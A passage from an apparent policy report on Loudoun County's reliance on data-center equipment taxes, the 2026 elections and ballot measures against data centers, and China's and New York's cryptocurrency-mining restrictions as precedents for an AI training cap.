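Some residents say they would accept a higher tax bill to stop the data centers. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher, told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year. On a $750,000 house, that is an increase of 20 cents per $100 of assessed value. If every property owner paid that increase, it would raise at most $580 million, less than half of what the county expects from data centers.

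### The tax on servers

Loudoun taxes data centers' land and buildings at the same $0.805 rate as houses, and the computer equipment inside at $4.15.

Equipment probably brings in about twice as much tax as real estate. Data centers' land and buildings were worth $41 billion in 2025, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The coalition's figures show the value of commercial and industrial property growing by 31% in 2026. If data center real estate grew at the same rate, it would now be worth about $54 billion and yield about $430 million in tax. That would leave roughly $870 million of the $1.3 billion for equipment.

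The county works out the equipment tax from what the owner originally paid:

tax = original cost × assessment percentage × 4.15%

The assessment percentage falls every year. *Virginia Loudoun County Property Tax Updates*, a guide from the tax consultancy DMA, gives the schedule that took effect in 2026. The table applies that schedule to $1 billion of servers that the owner never replaces.

| Tax year after purchase | Assessment percentage | Tax |
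|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | $24.9 million |
| Second | 45% | $18.7 million |
| Third | 30% | $12.5 million |
| Fourth | 15% | $6.2 million |
| Fifth | 10% | $4.2 million |
| Sixth and later | 5% | $2.1 million a year |

The county collects $68.5 million over six years, almost two thirds of it in the first two. The previous schedule started at 50% and fell by ten points a year, so the county would have collected $20.8 million from the same servers in the first year and $8.3 million in the fourth. The new schedule raises more from new equipment but makes the county's revenue more sensitive to a pause in purchases.

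Virginia and Loudoun County have opposite interests in data centers' server purchases, because the state gives up sales tax on the servers while the county gains property tax.

### Full buildings, falling revenue

Data centers contain equipment of different ages. Suppose an owner buys $1 billion of servers for a campus in equal amounts over five years, then stops buying but keeps every machine running.

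| Years without purchases | Assessed value | Yearly tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $320 million | $13.3 million | |
| One | $210 million | $8.7 million | −34% |
| Two | $130 million | $5.4 million | −59% |
| Three | $80 million | $3.3 million | −75% |

The campus would use as much electricity and employ the same operators as before, but after three years the county would receive only a quarter of the equipment tax.

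If the same percentages applied to all of Loudoun, the county would lose about $300 million of the estimated $870 million in the first year, and about $650 million by the third. The first-year loss alone would be nearly three times this year's increase for schools. To replace it, the county would have to raise the real estate tax rate by at least 10 cents, or $750 a year on a $750,000 house. The estimate assumes that the equipment in the county was bought evenly over five years. Purchases have probably been growing, but even growth of 25% a year would only change the first-year fall from 34% to 32%.

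Owners have to declare the equipment they have in the county as of January 1 each year, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. If companies bought no equipment in 2027, the county's tax revenue would drop as soon as the 2028 tax year.

A ceiling on training runs would still let owners buy chips for inference. A limit that allowed only replacement of old chips would stop revenue from growing but not necessarily reduce it. If owners spent as much on replacements as on the originals, the campus in the example would keep paying $13.3 million. They would probably spend less if the limit applied to total computing power, because newer chips tend to do more work per dollar. The full loss in the table would require a ban on new chips, or a construction halt that treated replacing servers as "upgrading".

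The county could recover some of the money by changing its schedule. Virginia law requires assessments to reflect fair market value, and old chips might hold their value much better if nobody could buy new ones. Robert Wertz, the county's commissioner of the revenue, revised the schedule for 2026 after consultants compared it with market values, so he could presumably revise it again. The county's schedule for heavy equipment falls more slowly. Under that schedule, the campus would pay $9.1 million after three years without purchases, instead of $3.3 million.

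Taxes on the buildings should also hold up better. Virginia State Budget's *Real Property Tax* (2026) explains that state law requires counties to value data center fixtures that count as real estate at cost less depreciation, not by the income they generate, so a drop in rents would not immediately reduce their assessed value. But Ryan's *Loudoun County Data Center Real Estate Assessment Values Set to Increase* (2024) reported that most of that year's 25% rise came from the county raising its estimate of what a megawatt of data center capacity was worth. A long slump could reverse some of these gains.

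### What county officials have warned about

Loudoun has already had a small version of this problem. The county once overestimated its revenue because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to grid problems, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. *Loudoun's Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs*, from Bacon's Rebellion, noted that owners can also afford to hold a building for a while without filling it with servers. The county's assistant finance director, Caleb Weitz, attributed an earlier disappointment to the pandemic and changes in the industry.

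Forecasts have also been too low. In fiscal 2018 the county budgeted for $154.9 million from its tax on business computer equipment and collected $195.2 million, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* (2019). Collecting 26% more than budgeted is easy to manage, but the gap shows how hard this revenue is to predict even without a treaty.

The supervisors responded by creating a Revenue Stabilization Fund. Data Center Dynamics reported that the original proposal could set aside more than $70 million, about a quarter of the first-year loss estimated above. Wertz told Marketplace that the fund is meant for "blips in the budget" and that most of its money will come from data center taxes. The fund could give the county time to adjust to a cap but couldn't replace the revenue for long.

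Officials also expect the growth to end even without a cap. The county's budget director, Megan Bourke, told Marketplace that elected officials would eventually have to raise revenue or cut spending. Even Rizer, the county's main promoter of data centers, acknowledged that the business has collapsed before, in a 2025 presentation with a slide titled "Bubble, burst, bubble, burst, boom".

According to the Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition's *County Fiscal Vision*, the county is now trying to stabilize its dependence on data centers by slowing the growth of spending, relying more on ordinary property tax, and refusing to cut data centers' taxes. It also plans to spend "excess" data center revenue on construction projects it would otherwise have borrowed for. Its building program for 2027–32 includes $1.25 billion from local taxes, up from $903 million in the 2025–30 program.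 Construction is a sensible use of unreliable money because a county can postpone a road more easily than it can lay off teachers. But supervisors are also adding staff and raising pay, and those costs will continue even if data center revenue falls.

### Counties that charge less

Other Virginia counties have given up part of this revenue to attract data centers. Henrico County, near Richmond, taxes data center equipment at $2.60 per $100 of assessed value, according to its economic development authority. It assesses the equipment at 50% of cost in the first year, 30% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% after that. Henrico would collect $33.8 million over six years from the same $1 billion of servers, about half of what Loudoun would. The Fredericksburg Free Press reported a rate of $1.25 in a newer market south of Washington. With Loudoun's assessment schedule, that rate would raise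 $20.6 million from the servers.

These counties' low rates have an effect similar to a full abatement. The counties have given up revenue on every server, so they have less to lose from a cap. If purchases stopped at a $1 billion campus with equipment of mixed ages, Henrico would lose $2.1 million in the first year, while Loudoun would lose $4.6 million. A low rate may still be worthwhile for a county that would otherwise get no data centers. Loudoun can charge more partly because internet companies began building there in the 1990s, along existing fiber-optic lines.

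Louisa County, in central Virginia, depends on data centers that haven't opened. It has cut its tax rate on cars and other personal property. According to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*, the county says early revenue from data centers under construction played a major role. A county official named Williams said that a lower rate, unlike a rebate, continues until the board raises it. If a cap stopped those projects halfway, Louisa's supervisors would have to reverse the tax cut before the county had received most of the revenue they expected.

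### How many people work there

JLARC found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors. Building one takes 12 to 18 months and employs about 1,500 people at its peak, about 30 times as many as work there once it is finished.

These figures come from industry representatives, who had no obvious reason to understate the permanent jobs. They also fit the statewide totals. Virginia had about 340 data center buildings in 2024. At 50 workers each, they would employ 17,000 people. The *Data Center Academic Report* (2022), a university study, counted more than 13,000 data center workers in the state two years earlier.

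The industry often cites a larger number, JLARC's estimate that data centers contribute 74,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in labor income a year to Virginia's economy. But 59,000 of those jobs are in construction and only 15,000 are in operations. The operations jobs pay well, at about $80,000 each, or $1.2 billion of the labor income. The construction jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new buildings.

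Loudoun has more than 250 data centers, according to WTOP News' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). If each employed 50 people, they would employ about 12,500 in total, and the county would collect roughly $100,000 in tax per worker. Some of these workers presumably live in other counties and can't vote in Loudoun. The county's interest in data centers therefore comes mostly from its budget, and only in small part from residents whose jobs depend on them.

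Statewide totals are a poor guide to whether a single project will deliver the jobs its developer promised. Nobody can test Meta's promise for Hyperion, for example, until the campus is finished. A county deciding on tax breaks before construction has to rely on the company's estimate or on experience at smaller sites.

### Who speaks for the industry

Data centers employ few permanent workers, so the industry needs other local allies, and county officials are probably the most useful. During Virginia's 2026 budget fight, Loudoun County's Buddy Rizer urged legislators to keep the state's promise on the sales-tax exemption and said data centers had invested more than $200 billion in Virginia, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. He had good reason to defend the exemption, since his county collects property tax on the exempt servers every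 year while the state bears most of the cost of the tax break. Legislators may also take a county official more seriously than a company lobbyist.

Not everyone in Loudoun agrees with Rizer. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* called for an end to the exemption. The committee's members would still benefit from low property taxes if data centers stayed after repeal, so their position isn't necessarily against their own interests.

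Landowners can gain a lot from one sale. According to Rizer's presentation, the assessed value of data centers per square foot is three times that of the next most valuable use. An owner with suitable land and a power connection therefore has a strong reason to lobby for approval, but has much less at stake in the industry after the sale.

Contractors and building trades unions have a more lasting interest in continued construction. The *Data Center Academic Report* found that specialized firms in Northern Virginia worked continuously on building and expanding data centers. According to JLARC's research, data centers made up a third to half of the construction trades' current projects and nearly two thirds of their backlog. A construction halt would hurt these firms and workers long before it affected the county's tax revenue. They might not object to a training cap if companies kept building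 data centers for inference.

Homeowners benefit greatly from the industry but are unreliable supporters of it. They get a lower tax rate whether or not they defend it, while people living near a new building or power line have a specific project to oppose. Across Virginia, the share of people comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to a Washington Post–Schar School poll.

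### Loudoun's limits on new sites

In March 2025 the supervisors voted 7–2 to stop approving data centers automatically on land already zoned for them. Developers now need a special exception from the board unless they applied before February 12, 2025. In September 2026 the supervisors delayed a vote on a proposal to stop 23 of the exempt projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). They may have feared lawsuits from the developers as well as lost revenue.

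A month later, Amazon gave up its plan for data centers on a former university campus in Ashburn, which residents and elected officials had fought (Alnwick (2026), in *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). Then, on November 17, the board paused all new data centers. Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, reports that the pause lasts 12 months and also covers electrical substations, while Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reports that it lasts 10 months.

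These votes show that a county can restrict data centers even when it depends on them for more than a third of its revenue, but Loudoun might still reject a limit on chips. The pause still lets existing data centers replace their servers, so the county can keep most of its revenue while satisfying residents who don't want more buildings. The pause could also make existing sites more valuable by keeping out competitors.

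The tax schedule suggests that steadily replacing old servers would keep the county's revenue level, so Marketplace is only partly right that the county has to keep approving new data centers to maintain its income. Replacement wouldn't, however, provide the growth that has paid for recent school budgets. Unlike the county's pause on new data centers, a ban on new chips would reduce tax revenue from the existing ones, while residents would still have all the buildings and power lines. Supervisors who voted for the pause could therefore still have a strong reason to oppose a chip ban.

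## The 2026 elections as a test of political strength

On November 3, 2026, voters across the United States opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and two weeks later Loudoun County paused new ones. In the same election, Democrats who had called for tighter rules won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political network, lost its most expensive race of the general election. Utilities and construction unions probably kept more of their influence, because they rely less on elections and more on commission hearings and negotiations with legislators.

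### Forty-one local votes

Bonatesta (2026) sorted the measures for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The table regroups them by effect.

| Effect of the vote | Measures |
|---|---|
| Bans all data centers | 5 |
| Bans large data centers, or all of them with narrow exceptions | 12 |
| Pauses development for six months | 3 |
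| Adds zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Denies a developer rezoning, land or terms at a particular site | 6 |
| Advises officials against data centers without binding them | 9 |
| Rejects an extra review of new development (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Only 20 of the votes ban or pause construction across a community, and some of those bans apply only to large sites. The nine advisory votes, including all seven in Illinois, have no legal force. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio towns banned data centers using more than 25 MW, the size at which AEP Ohio's tariff begins.

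Sources differ on the number of states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) names ten: California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gives thirteen and links to Ballotpedia's list for the whole year. Both figures are probably right, because voters decided six other measures before November and will decide three more in December. Arkansas is an eleventh state, because the city of Clarksville votes in December. Michigan is probably a twelfth, since an April version of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* included a rezoning vote there. The thirteenth presumably held one of the other early votes.

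Mahoney reports that 77% of voters in these contests opposed data centers. These voters aren't a national sample, because more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, and opponents collect signatures where they expect to win. But statewide polls give similar results. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll cited by Trapnell found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. In Wisconsin, 69% of voters thought data centers' costs outweighed their benefits, including 62% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, according to *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*, a newsletter from the government relations firm MultiState.

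Opponents have had more trouble organizing statewide. Conserve Ohio, a citizens' group, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten. It also proposed a statewide ban on data centers above 25 MW, which needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1 to reach the 2026 ballot. Nine days before the deadline, the group said it would aim for the 2027 ballot instead, Ballotpedia News reported. A statewide ban would threaten AEP Ohio much more than the local ones, since it could block almost every new project the utility's tariff covers.

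### New governors and a new majority in Georgia

Democrats won at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, according to the Associated Press report *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026). The winners in Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised moratoriums on new data centers, Mansoor writes in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (2026). Democrats also won control of Congress and at least 11 state legislative chambers, by Bonatesta's count.

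Georgia voters also elect the five utility commissioners, who decide which power plants the state's main utility may build and what it may charge for them. Democrats won two seats in 2025 after campaigning on electricity bills. In 2026 they kept both seats and won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996, Ruddock reports. The new majority can refuse future plants but would find it harder to undo earlier approvals.

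Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, looked at the 34 races for governor in which the AP had named a winner. It found that 32 of the winners supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The AI security consultancy 10a Labs runs the project and may have a commercial reason to draw attention to risks to AI, since it advises on them.

The 32 is a weak measure of serious opposition, since even the industry supports some regulation. In S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026), Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said data centers should pay their full cost of service and leave no stranded costs for other customers. A governor who wants only that would presumably count among the 32. The 12 who support a ban or moratorium, about a third of the winners, are a better measure.

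It is also hard to know how many of these candidates won because of data centers. The AP cautioned that data centers weren't among the top issues for most voters, although candidates often connected them to the cost of living. In *Energy affordability tops voter concerns in election set to shake up Congress*, DiGangi (2026) describes energy bills as central to the campaign. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide, so many of their candidates would probably have won without mentioning data centers.

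Local elections are better evidence because the data center is sometimes the main issue. Earlier in 2026, four city council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats over their support for a $6 billion project, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). Council members deciding on a rezoning request may give that result more weight than any national poll.

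### What each side spent

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, the AP reported, citing data from the research firm AdImpact. Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one. An ad counts even if only one line mentions data centers, so the total reflects how useful politicians found the subject rather than the size of an organized campaign against the industry.

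According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI, while another, Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

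The table shows the main competitive races that Leading the Future and groups linked to it entered.

| Race | Position | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Against Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | For Darline Graham, Republican | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st District | For Aaron Flint, Republican | $590,000 | Flint conceded |
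| North Carolina's 1st District | For Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Florida's 25th District | For Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |

Even the success in New York was limited. Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina the money may have hurt Graham, because her opponent, Annie Andrews, used it to call her "Data Center Darline".

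Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished the elections with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The network's total spending may be higher than its direct spending suggests. An Intercept analysis, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. Its affiliate Build American AI also campaigned in Ohio.

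The AI industry's election record can look stronger or weaker than it was. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that super PACs raise their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, claimed a 92% success rate but won only 10 of 18 competitive contests. However, most of the two industries' combined $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups, including the $64 million they spent in the Ohio Senate race. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, won that race after making data centers central to his campaign, but his victory was a defeat for cryptocurrency money and only indirectly for AI money.

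Public First's candidates also did badly. The group spent $857,000 on Moskowitz's Republican opponent. Another Republican it had supported lost in Alabama, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). If Republicans lost with money from either side, the party's bad year probably explains more of the results than AI policy does. But nothing in the results suggests that AI money can protect a politician from an unpopular data center.

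### Whether the winners can keep their promises

The governors who promised moratoriums in Ohio, Texas and Georgia will face legislatures that Democrats don't fully control. Bonatesta lists no Ohio chamber among those that changed hands. In Texas, Democrats won only the House, and Georgia's Senate stayed Republican. A governor can do some things alone, as Ohio's current governor did when he stopped considering applications for tax breaks, but a lasting moratorium would probably need Republican votes.

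Maine and Wisconsin are more likely to pass a moratorium. Maine's legislature approved a statewide one in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and opponents elsewhere then turned to local ballot measures, according to MultiState. The veto was a success for the industry, but that success may not last, because Mills's successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. Four Maine communities also approved their own restrictions in November.

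In Wisconsin, Democrats now control both chambers and the governorship. Governor-elect David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line. He then supported one and promised to abolish the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers. But two days after the election, he described milder proposals to the AP, including more disclosure of water and energy use, proof of community support for each project, and protection for ratepayers.

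The record of Virginia's governor is a reason to expect more retreats like this. Goldman (2025) reported in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* that Abigail Spanberger made data centers' energy demands a theme of her 2025 campaign. Once in office, she opposed the state Senate's attempt to end data centers' tax exemption early, and the legislature kept it. Texas also still has its exemption. Senator-elect James Talarico has called for Texas to end it, but a US senator has no vote in the state legislature.

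Construction unions make such retreats more likely. An electrical workers' union lobbied alongside the industry in Virginia, where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. Because unions are an important part of the Democratic coalition, a Democratic victory doesn't weaken them as it might weaken a business group that had supported Republicans. Unions can also offer a new governor a compromise, such as allowing construction if data centers pay for their own power and hire union workers. A governor who had promised tighter rules could accept that and say they had kept their promise.

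The industry is preparing for the same kind of bargain. Two days after the election, OpenAI published a list of commitments to communities that host data centers and asked policymakers to write clear rules. Diorio told the AP that he expected winning candidates to pursue the moratoriums they had promised, and warned that communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. The warning is accurate for a county like Loudoun, but it will matter less in a town that has never had a data center.

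### Decisions that voters rarely see

Utilities have most of their influence in regulatory cases, which few voters follow. These cases last for months and depend on technical evidence about costs and forecasts. The utility supplies much of this evidence, and some of it may be confidential. A household that would save a few dollars a month has little reason to hire a lawyer, while the utility may have billions of dollars at stake.

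Louisiana is the clearest case, because a regulatory executive at Entergy edited commissioners' motions and the commission later excused Meta from substantiating its figures. The vote on the next seven gas plants is due on December 16, six weeks after the elections and probably before the two departing commissioners leave. Even if their successors are skeptical, they may not be able to cancel the plants easily.

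The attorneys general of Arizona and Michigan have challenged their states' regulators over data centers and electric rates, S&P Global reported in January 2026. They complained that the commissions made decisions with too little transparency and public involvement.

Decisions that draw little public attention don't always favor data centers. Harvard's Belfer Center found that a stalemate in Virginia's legislature had prevented meaningful changes in the law. But the state's utility commission approved separate terms for large customers of Dominion Energy, the main utility there. The terms require these customers to pay for 85% of their transmission capacity while a site is growing. This protects both households and Dominion, which is one reason such a rule can pass with little opposition.

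The elections will change some of these decisions, but slowly. Governors in Ohio and Texas appoint utility commissioners to staggered terms, so a new governor can't replace them all at once. According to *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* (Allsup, 2026), newly elected leaders in PJM states will help write rules on when data centers must reduce their electricity use. Utilities and data center companies will also help negotiate these rules, and they have much more experience doing so than most new officials.

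This kind of influence helps a utility get a power plant approved but would be less useful against an international training cap. Congress and the White House would make the main decisions about a treaty, probably with far more public attention than a rate case gets. A utility's relationship with three commissioners in Baton Rouge would have little effect on those decisions, although its parent company could still lobby senators.

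### The 191 GW estimate

After the elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Analysts and industry sources told Wilden that a slowdown could raise risks for utilities.

The capacity at risk is too large to be a forecast of lost demand. S&P Global expected US data centers to need 82.3 GW in 2026 and, in its more recent forecast, about 183 GW in 2030. The capacity at risk is larger than the 2030 total and nearly twice the growth expected by then. Many of the projects must be speculative, due after 2030, or listed at a higher capacity than they would use.

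AEP Ohio's shrinking queue gives a rough way to discount the estimate:

share that signed = 5.642 GW ÷ 30 GW = 19%

serious capacity at risk = 191 GW × 19% = 36 GW

The 19% comes from one utility and may not apply in Texas. But 36 GW is about what a training cap would remove if it halved the expected growth of US AI data centers to 2030. Power companies therefore already face a political risk of roughly that size without a treaty.

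Unlike a training cap, a state moratorium would mostly move campuses to other states, so AEP Ohio might lose a customer while a utility in Indiana gained one. The moratoriums that seem most likely to pass, in Maine and Wisconsin, would affect little of the capacity that Orennia counted, since most of it is in the three states where governors need Republican help.

Some of the power industry seems fairly calm about the results. Three weeks after the election, Vistra's James Burke said they had provided some clarity and that inflated connection queues were a particular problem in Texas, Howland reported. Burke is fairly credible on the queues because his company profits from high demand forecasts and has little reason to call them exaggerated. But he may also have wanted to reassure investors that any moratorium would mostly stop projects that nobody was going to build.

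Opposition also stops real projects. S&P Global reported that Data Center Watch identified 20 projects, worth an estimated $100 billion, that developers delayed or canceled in the second quarter of 2025. That was more than Data Center Watch had found in the previous two years combined, and it happened more than a year before the midterms.

### Opposition to data centers is not support for a training cap

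None of the 41 measures was about whether governments should limit AI training. According to Trapnell, supporters of the bans worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land. A cap on training that let companies keep building data centers for inference would do little about most of these concerns. A ban in one Ohio town also has no effect on training runs elsewhere, such as in Texas.

The Ohio and Wisconsin polls also asked only about data centers. Someone could want a moratorium in Ohio and still want American companies to develop AI as quickly as possible elsewhere, while someone who fears advanced AI might accept a local data center that handles hospital records or streams films.

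The two kinds of opposition overlap. Mansoor quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, describing the votes as a tangible way for people to fight back against technology billionaires. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill addresses both AI safety and electricity bills, which gives both groups a reason to support it. Lasher and Bores both ran on AI safety in New York, so at least some politicians think the subject attracts votes, though a Democratic primary in Manhattan is a poor guide to how Ohioans will vote.

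Supporters of a training cap would therefore have to persuade people who dislike data centers that a cap would help them. That could be easier in New Jersey, where a cap might lower household bills, than in Louisiana, where it might raise them. Utilities would have to persuade the same voters, many of whom already blame data centers for their bills, that a cap would hurt them. Utilities could probably persuade some voters in places like Louisiana, but after the November results they have little reason to expect voters to defend the AI industry for its own sake.

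## Cryptocurrency mining bans and how utilities and host regions reacted

No government has yet capped AI training, but several have restricted cryptocurrency mining, another kind of computing that uses a lot of electricity. China banned it in 2021. In 2022 New York State paused some new projects, and British Columbia stopped connecting new cryptocurrency mines to its main grid. Hydropower producers in China lost customers who paid more than the grid did, while some North American utilities supported the limits because they were short of cheap power.

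Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, records payments without a bank. In a system called proof of work, computers around the world compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner adds the latest payments to a shared record and earns new bitcoins. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners look for places where it is cheap.

### China's ban and the provinces with surplus power

China hosted about 65% of the world's Bitcoin mining in April 2020, according to a University of Cambridge estimate cited by Fortune (2021). Remote regions welcomed the revenue. Sichuan, a southwestern province with many dams, also wanted miners to use hydropower that would otherwise go to waste in the rainy season.

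Inner Mongolia, which relies on coal, banned cryptocurrency mining in March 2021 after missing its energy-saving targets, and in May a Chinese central government committee called for a national crackdown. Sichuan hesitated, and its energy regulator invited the grid company, the power trading center and electricity suppliers to a meeting on June 2 and asked how a shutdown would affect wasted hydropower, according to Sixth Tone's *After Inner Mongolia Bitcoin Ban, Sichuan Mulls Mining Shutdown* (2021). South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown* reported that the meeting led to no change in policy.

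About two weeks later, the national planning agency told power companies in Sichuan to clear out the miners, according to Barrett (2021) in *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off*. The shutdown order named 26 mines. Officials had previously praised nine of them as model users of surplus power, according to Feng and Borak in *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China*.

In September a national notice banned new mines and barred power producers from supplying miners anywhere in China. Under the notice, the central government also judges local officials' energy saving partly by whether they block new mines, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Sichuan added a surcharge of 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about six times what some miners had been paying. Chinese courts began refusing to enforce mining contracts.

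The hydropower producers therefore had a chance to explain what they would lose, but that didn't save their customers. The producers already had little political influence. The year before, regulators had told a fifth of Sichuan's 5,025 small hydropower stations to close, many of them for environmental reasons or because they lacked proper approval. Officials who helped miners also took a personal risk. The Communist Party expelled a senior official in Jiangxi province after investigators found that he had supported mining, Forkast reported.

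### What the hydropower owners lost

Zhang Huifu, who owned a 9 MW station in Sichuan, told Yicai Global that miners paid him 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour and the grid paid 0.26. Without the miners, he would lose 0.06 yuan on each kilowatt-hour the grid bought instead, and the full 0.32 on any it didn't buy.

Neighboring Yunnan gives an idea of the total. Its authorities ordered 246 small and medium-sized stations to stop supplying miners, which they said could save about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At Zhang's prices, the stations' yearly loss would be:

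if the grid bought everything: 2 billion × 0.06 = 120 million yuan ($19 million)

if the grid bought nothing: 2 billion × 0.32 = 640 million yuan ($99 million)

The higher figure is possible in a wet summer. In 2020, Chinese dams released enough unused water to generate 30.1 billion kilowatt-hours, 15 times what the Yunnan stations had been selling to miners.

Journalists disagreed about how much harm the ban did. Small hydropower stations appeared for sale online in the summer of 2021, and Borak's *Hydropower plants go on sale in China amid mining crackdown* blamed the loss of demand from miners. Yicai Global found that owners were selling because of weak profits and environmental pressure. Zhang's finances support Yicai's explanation. He had paid 80 million yuan for his station and was earning little more than 1 million a year even with miners as customers, so the ban probably worsened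 an already bad investment.

Some station owners ignored the ban. Weeks later, at least two people were still advertising space in Sichuan for mining machines powered directly by hydropower plants, according to The Block's *Chinese crypto miners are dumping GPUs on secondhand trading site*. One Sichuan county had cleared 191 small hydropower-related facilities since 2021, and inspectors were still checking stations in 2023 (ChainCatcher's *Multiple regions in Sichuan are cracking down on virtual currency "mining"* (2023)).

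### Where the machines went

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the computing power used to mine Bitcoin. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that China's share was already falling sharply before the ban.

| Date | China's estimated share | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 65% | Cambridge |
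| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| Summer 2021 | About zero | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |

Trucks carried mining machines into Kazakhstan, where mining companies received many calls from owners looking for space, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). Other machines went to North America, especially Texas. By January 2022, the United States had 38% of the world's mining and Kazakhstan had 13%, Cambridge Judge Business School reported.

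It also attributed China's return to 21% to covert mining. The fast recovery suggests that many machines never left China and that their owners hid their location for a few months, in which case the figure of zero was wrong. Officials found hundreds of covert miners using electricity at public institutions in a search that included the wealthy coastal provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangsu, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021).

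China still had a substantial share of mining four years after the ban, which the research firm CryptoQuant put at 15–20% in 2025, slightly above Hashrate Index's estimate. A Reuters report carried by Channels TV (2025) attributes the comeback to low power prices and rapid data center construction in energy-rich provinces. Power suppliers with surplus electricity also have little reason to check what their customers use it for. The 2021 notice had told officials to treat cloud computing and big data differently from mining, although many of the mines closed in Sichuan already called themselves technology or big data companies.

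### New York's two-year pause

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on November 22, 2022, was much narrower. For two years, it barred the state from issuing new, renewed or expanded air permits to fossil fuel plants that supplied proof-of-work mines directly rather than through the public grid. It also required a study of mining's environmental effects.

Environmental groups, including Earthjustice and Food & Water Watch, supported New York's moratorium on proof-of-work mining. The mining industry lobbied hard against it (The Block, *New York Governor Hochul signs moratorium on proof-of-work mining*, 2022). The legislature had passed the bill by June, but Governor Hochul waited nearly six months to sign it (Beattie, 2022). By then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt, which probably hurt the industry's case.

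Hosts and utilities lost little immediately. A plant with a valid permit could keep mining until the permit expired, and mines that bought power from the grid could still expand. Much of upstate New York's mining was near large hydropower dams, so the law barely affected it. Even the affected plants could sell electricity instead of mining. An executive at the company that owned Greenidge, an upstate power plant with its own mine, had said in 2020 that it did whichever paid better at the time.

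New York's two-year pause was due to end in November 2024. The owner of a power plant could wait that long, so the pause is weak evidence of how a power company would respond to a permanent limit.

### What mining cost other customers in upstate New York

*When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) estimated how much miners had raised other people's electricity bills in upstate New York. It found mines in only 15 communities, but the wholesale market connects the whole region, so a mine in one town can raise prices in another.

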